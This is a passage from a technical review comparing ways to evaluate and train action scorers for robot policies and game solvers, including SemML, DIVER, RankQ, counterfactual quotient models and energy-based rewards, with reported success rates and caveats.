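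A more lenient measure can make the learned value look better than it is. In all six mixed states, the learned value's top eight candidates included at least one success. But eight candidates chosen at random would include one 85% of the time, and the program still has to pick one of the eight.

The researchers then ran a larger test with one state from each of 64 attempts, executing all 32 predicted movements before the policy planned again. This time 13 states were mixed, spread across all four tasks. A random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, the learned value 51.6% and the oracle 59.4%. The learned value's 1.4-point gain over a random choice has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 5.8 points.

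Even that small gain depends on how the program breaks ties. In one state, several candidates tied for the highest learned value, and the program picked the first on the list. Picking among them at random would have reduced the overall gain to 0.1 points. The vision-language model had a tie for first place in 33 of the 64 states, and breaking those ties at random lowers its success rate from 50.0% to 48.1%.

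In both tests, the researchers ran each candidate to the end of the task only once, so some of the oracle's advantage may come from luck later in the attempt instead of a better first choice. The predicted images may also not show the difference between a good action and a bad one, in which case no scorer that uses only those images could detect it. The researchers didn't save the real images that followed each candidate, so they can't distinguish this problem from poor scoring.

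### A score for advice about a whole state

Pair accuracy has the same weakness as within-state AUROC. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four moves, one far better than the other three. Suppose one model correctly orders only the three pairs that include the best move, and another correctly orders only the three pairs that don't. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first model recommends the best move.

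SemML determines whether any system could satisfy a logical specification whatever its environment does. A specification might require, for example, that the system answer every request at the next step. SemML turns the specification into a game between the system and its environment. The game may be too large to build completely, so a learned model ranks the moves in each state and SemML explores the highest-ranked ones first. A wrong ranking slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer, because an exact solver checks the part of the game explored so far.

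To compare models, Křetínský and colleagues score the advice for a whole state:

score = value of the recommended move / value of the best move.

They estimate these values by searching the game tree. A quick win is worth more than a slow one, so winning moves are not all tied. They leave out states that the player can't win, because the ratio has no meaning there, and states where all moves are equally good, because every model would score 1. On test games from four classes of state, random advice scored about 0.50, the ranking rule from Strix, the previous leading tool, scored 0.59 to 0.75, and the model they chose scored 0.75 to 0.93.

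The ratio doesn't measure how much a decision matters. Choosing a move worth 0.01 when the best is worth 0.02 gets the same score as choosing one worth 0.45 when the best is worth 0.90. The ratio also leaves out the time a model takes to run. Křetínský and colleagues tried larger models that were much more accurate on pairs, but the models were so slow that the tool solved fewer problems.

The final test was therefore the number of problems solved within 30 minutes. On 200 large synthetic problems built the same way as the training data, the tool solved 83 with the learned model and 67 with Strix's ranking rule in its place. On problems from an annual competition, it solved 1,000 with the model and 999 without. The tool as a whole beat Strix, which solved 978, but nearly all of that lead came from other improvements. The state scores also came from synthetic games, which may be why they didn't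 predict the result on the competition problems.

### Physical robots and random outcomes

A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so its developers often have only recordings of finished attempts. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) proposed an early way to test action scores on these recordings. They considered tasks that end in success or failure and in which each action has a fixed result. They called an action *effective* if success is still possible after it and *catastrophic* if it isn't.

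A policy that starts from a solvable state fails only if it takes a catastrophic action. If the chance of doing so is at most ε at each of T steps, the chance of failure is at most Tε. With 20 steps and a 1% chance at each step, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time.

Every action in a successful recorded attempt must have been effective, but a failed attempt doesn't show which action ruined it. One of the paper's measures therefore compares the average score of actions from successful attempts with the average over all actions. Irpan and colleagues found that their approach could predict which policies trained in simulation would do better on a real robot that grasps objects from camera images. But the measure pools different states, so a scorer that only separates promising states from unpromising ones can do well on it.

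The two categories also depend on each action having a fixed result. If outcomes are random, an action with a 1% chance of eventual success and one with a 99% chance both count as leaving success possible.

Random outcomes can also mislead a program that chooses actions by scoring the states they lead to, even if the scorer is perfect. In a hypothetical example, the safe action always leads to a state worth 0.60. The risky action has a 60% chance of leading to a state worth 0.70 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, so its true value is 0.42. If the program samples one next state for each action and scores both, the risky action gets the higher score 60% of the time. The program's choices are then worth 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.49 on average, less than the 0.51 from choosing by coin toss.

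If the program predicts the most likely next state instead, it always picks the risky action. More candidates can also make things worse. With eight risky candidates and one safe one, at least one risky candidate gets a lucky sample 99.9% of the time. Averaging the scores of several sampled next states reduces the problem. The program then picks the risky action 22% of the time with three samples per action and 8% of the time with five. A network that scores the action directly avoids the problem if it has learned the average result.

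### Giving more weight to decisive states

Training can also focus on the choices a scorer will make. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to choose among action chunks proposed by a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction as input. The verifier learns from the policy's finished attempts, with every action labeled 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

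With unlimited data, these crude labels would be enough. The ideal verifier would score an action by how often it occurs in a given state in successful attempts compared with failed ones. This ratio is proportional to the odds of success after the action, so it would rank the candidates correctly. But data are limited, and most come from routine states, such as moving through empty space, where the candidates hardly differ and the verifier can learn little about choosing between them.

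DIVER therefore gives more weight to states where the policy's own proposals disagree. At each recorded state, it samples 32 candidate chunks and measures how much the policy's internal representations of them vary. It then standardizes this variance within each attempt, so that a state with average variance gets ũ = 0 and one a standard deviation higher gets ũ = 1. For an action with label y and predicted success probability f, the loss is

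−w [y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)], where w = exp(0.5 ũ).

A state with ũ = 1 thus counts e (about 2.7) times as much as one with ũ = −1. Weights that depend only on the state change which errors a small network makes when it can't fit everything, but they don't change what the ideal verifier outputs. DIVER's weights also depend slightly on the rest of the attempt, so this holds only approximately.

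Park and colleagues compared verifiers with and without these weights for two policies, π0 and π0.5. In RoboCasa, the program chose among 16 candidates at each step.

| Rule for choosing | RoboCasa, π0 | RoboCasa, π0.5 | Real robot, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 32.2% | 43.1% | 58.3% |
| Random choice among 16 | 33.0% | 44.1% | |
| Verifier, equal weights | 34.9% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Verifier, DIVER's weights | 38.1% | 54.7% | 71.9% |

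The weighting helped in all three comparisons, but the real-robot difference was only six more successes in 96 attempts, which chance could easily produce. For π0.5, the verifier with equal weights gave more than half of the total gain over a single sample, both in simulation and on the real robot, so predicting success directly was useful even without the weighting.

To check whether disagreement shows where a choice matters, Park and colleagues used simulation to estimate each candidate's chance of success in 500 RoboCasa states. They then calculated how much choosing the best candidate would improve on choosing one at random. This improvement had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the variance, so disagreement is a useful signal but far from precise.

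Disagreement among proposals also doesn't guarantee that a better one is available. *Beyond Visual Quality* picked four candidates out of 32 that were as far apart as possible. At least one of the four succeeded in 72.9% of the states, the same rate as for an ordinary set of four.

### Ordering constraints on actions

DIVER reweights its examples, but none of them compares two actions in the same state. *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) adds such comparisons to the training of a critic that estimates action values. The critic first learns from recorded attempts and then from new ones, while the policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

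Critics trained this way often overrate actions that are absent from the recordings. Two common remedies, CQL and its refinement Cal-QL, lower the scores of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. But lowering them also favours recorded actions from failed attempts, and when a policy starts with a success rate of 20%, most recorded actions come from failures.

RankQ instead creates worse actions artificially. For each action a from a successful attempt, it adds a little random noise, then twice as much. It also draws a completely random action and takes one that was recorded in an unrelated state. The critic should satisfy

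Q(s, a) > Q(s, a + noise) > Q(s, a + 2 × noise) > Q(s, random action),

and should also score a above the action from the unrelated state. For failed attempts, RankQ requires only that the recorded action score higher than a random one. Each required comparison adds this term to the usual loss for learning values:

log(1 + exp(Q(s, worse action) − Q(s, better action))).

The term is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.05 if the better action's score is 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it is 3 points lower. The critic can't reduce this loss just by detecting that a state is good.

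Choi and Xu tested RankQ on three simulated tasks, using 200 recorded attempts and 800 new ones for each task. The last column shows the best result among the methods that didn't use the ranking loss.

| Task | Initial policy | RankQ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Cube stacking | 24.0% | 94.0% | 29.7% |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5% | 80.0% | 39.3% |

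In cube-stacking tests, leaving out the actions from unrelated states caused a large drop in performance, while leaving out the random actions made little difference. The policy already avoided random movements, so the critic probably learned little from comparisons with them.

The advantage was smaller in some other settings. In a medium-sized maze, a critic trained without ranking or lowering any scores succeeded 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than RankQ at 97.7%. In a large maze, the same method never succeeded, while RankQ succeeded 91.2% of the time. Direct value learning was therefore enough when the task was easy to learn.

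Policies trained in simulation with much more data each attempted to stack cubes on a physical robot 72 times. The initial policy succeeded in 31 trials, Cal-QL in 61, and an early RankQ policy in 64. The fully trained RankQ policy succeeded in only 61. It had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator because objects hardly bounce there. RankQ's clearest benefit on the physical robot was speed, with successful trials taking 12 to 13 seconds, compared with nearly 15 for Cal-QL.

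Choi and Xu also report that RankQ's critic orders successful actions above the artificial ones more accurately than other critics do. But RankQ's critic was trained on these comparisons, so the test doesn't show how well it ranks the actions a policy would consider. RankQ also assumes that this order is correct. A noisy copy of an action may be better than the original, especially if the original attempt succeeded despite some clumsy movements. Choi and Xu acknowledge that their rule can fail where nearby actions have very different effects.

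### Learning only what an action changes

With a simulator, a scorer can learn from real outcomes of alternative actions instead of assumed ones. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) starts several simulated runs from the same state, each with a different first action. All the runs then use the same later actions and the same random events. The model learns how the result of each first action differs from the average across the runs.

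Let F(a) be the result after first action a, for example the discounted sum of everything the agent observes, and let F̄ be the average result over all the actions. The model's prediction κ(s, a) has a training loss of

the average over actions of |κ(s, a) − (F(a) − F̄)|².

Anything common to all the runs is removed from the target before training begins. The model also subtracts its average output over the actions, so its scores can't include an amount shared by all of them. Chen and colleagues show that this loss is equivalent to matching the difference between every pair of actions.

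Sharing the random events makes the comparisons much more precise. Suppose the random part of each result has a shared component with a standard deviation of 1 and a component specific to the action with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.42 if their random events are separate and 0.14 if they are shared. One pair of runs with shared events therefore gives the same precision as averaging about 100 pairs with separate events.

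Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simulated physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. They mixed 64 random variables that the agent could not influence into every observation. Their model ranked actions better than models of the same size that predicted complete futures. It could also rank actions for rewards not used in training, because it predicts changes in the observations and a reward only assigns weights to those changes. But the agent chose among only three or five actions, and the test measured the choice of the best first action over 12 steps, not success at a whole task.

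The comparison also included a network that predicts the value of each action directly. The test rewards did not depend on the 64 extra variables, so this network never had to predict them, and the subtraction could help it much less. Learning action values directly is therefore the natural alternative when developers know the reward in advance, although the network still has to predict the part of the value that all actions share.

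### A score that can't compare states

Some scorers have the opposite weakness to a value network and can rank actions in each state but can't tell which states are good. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, study a robot policy that learns an *energy* for each action from an expert's demonstrations, with lower energy for actions that the expert prefers. They assume that the expert chooses action a with probability

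π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where α controls how strongly the expert prefers better actions and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives the energy:

−log π(a|s) = −Q(s, a)/α + log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so the action with the lowest energy is the one with the highest value. But we can't tell from the demonstrations how good the state itself is. Suppose the expert has two actions worth 0.9 and 0.8 in one state, and two worth 0.2 and 0.1 in another. If α is 0.1, the expert picks the better action 73% of the time in both states, so the demonstrations look the same.

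A developer who relied on pooled AUROC could therefore reject an energy that works well for choosing actions. But that energy would be useless for deciding which of two attempts to continue.

It is also risky as a reward for a whole task, because the unknown term for each state can make some states more rewarding to visit than others. Ji and colleagues point out that this can change the best policy unless the term has the form of potential-based shaping. They therefore subtract a baseline for each state and keep only the relative preferences. They report that policies trained with this reward performed better than policies trained with several other methods of learning rewards from demonstrations.

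The exact ranking depends on the assumption about the expert and on a perfect fit. If an expert habitually takes a detour, the energy will score the detour as valuable. For an imperfect fit, Ji and colleagues prove that if the error in the energy's slope is at most η, the error in the energy difference between two actions is at most η times the distance between them. The error is therefore small for similar actions, but the true difference between them is usually small too, so their order can still be wrong.
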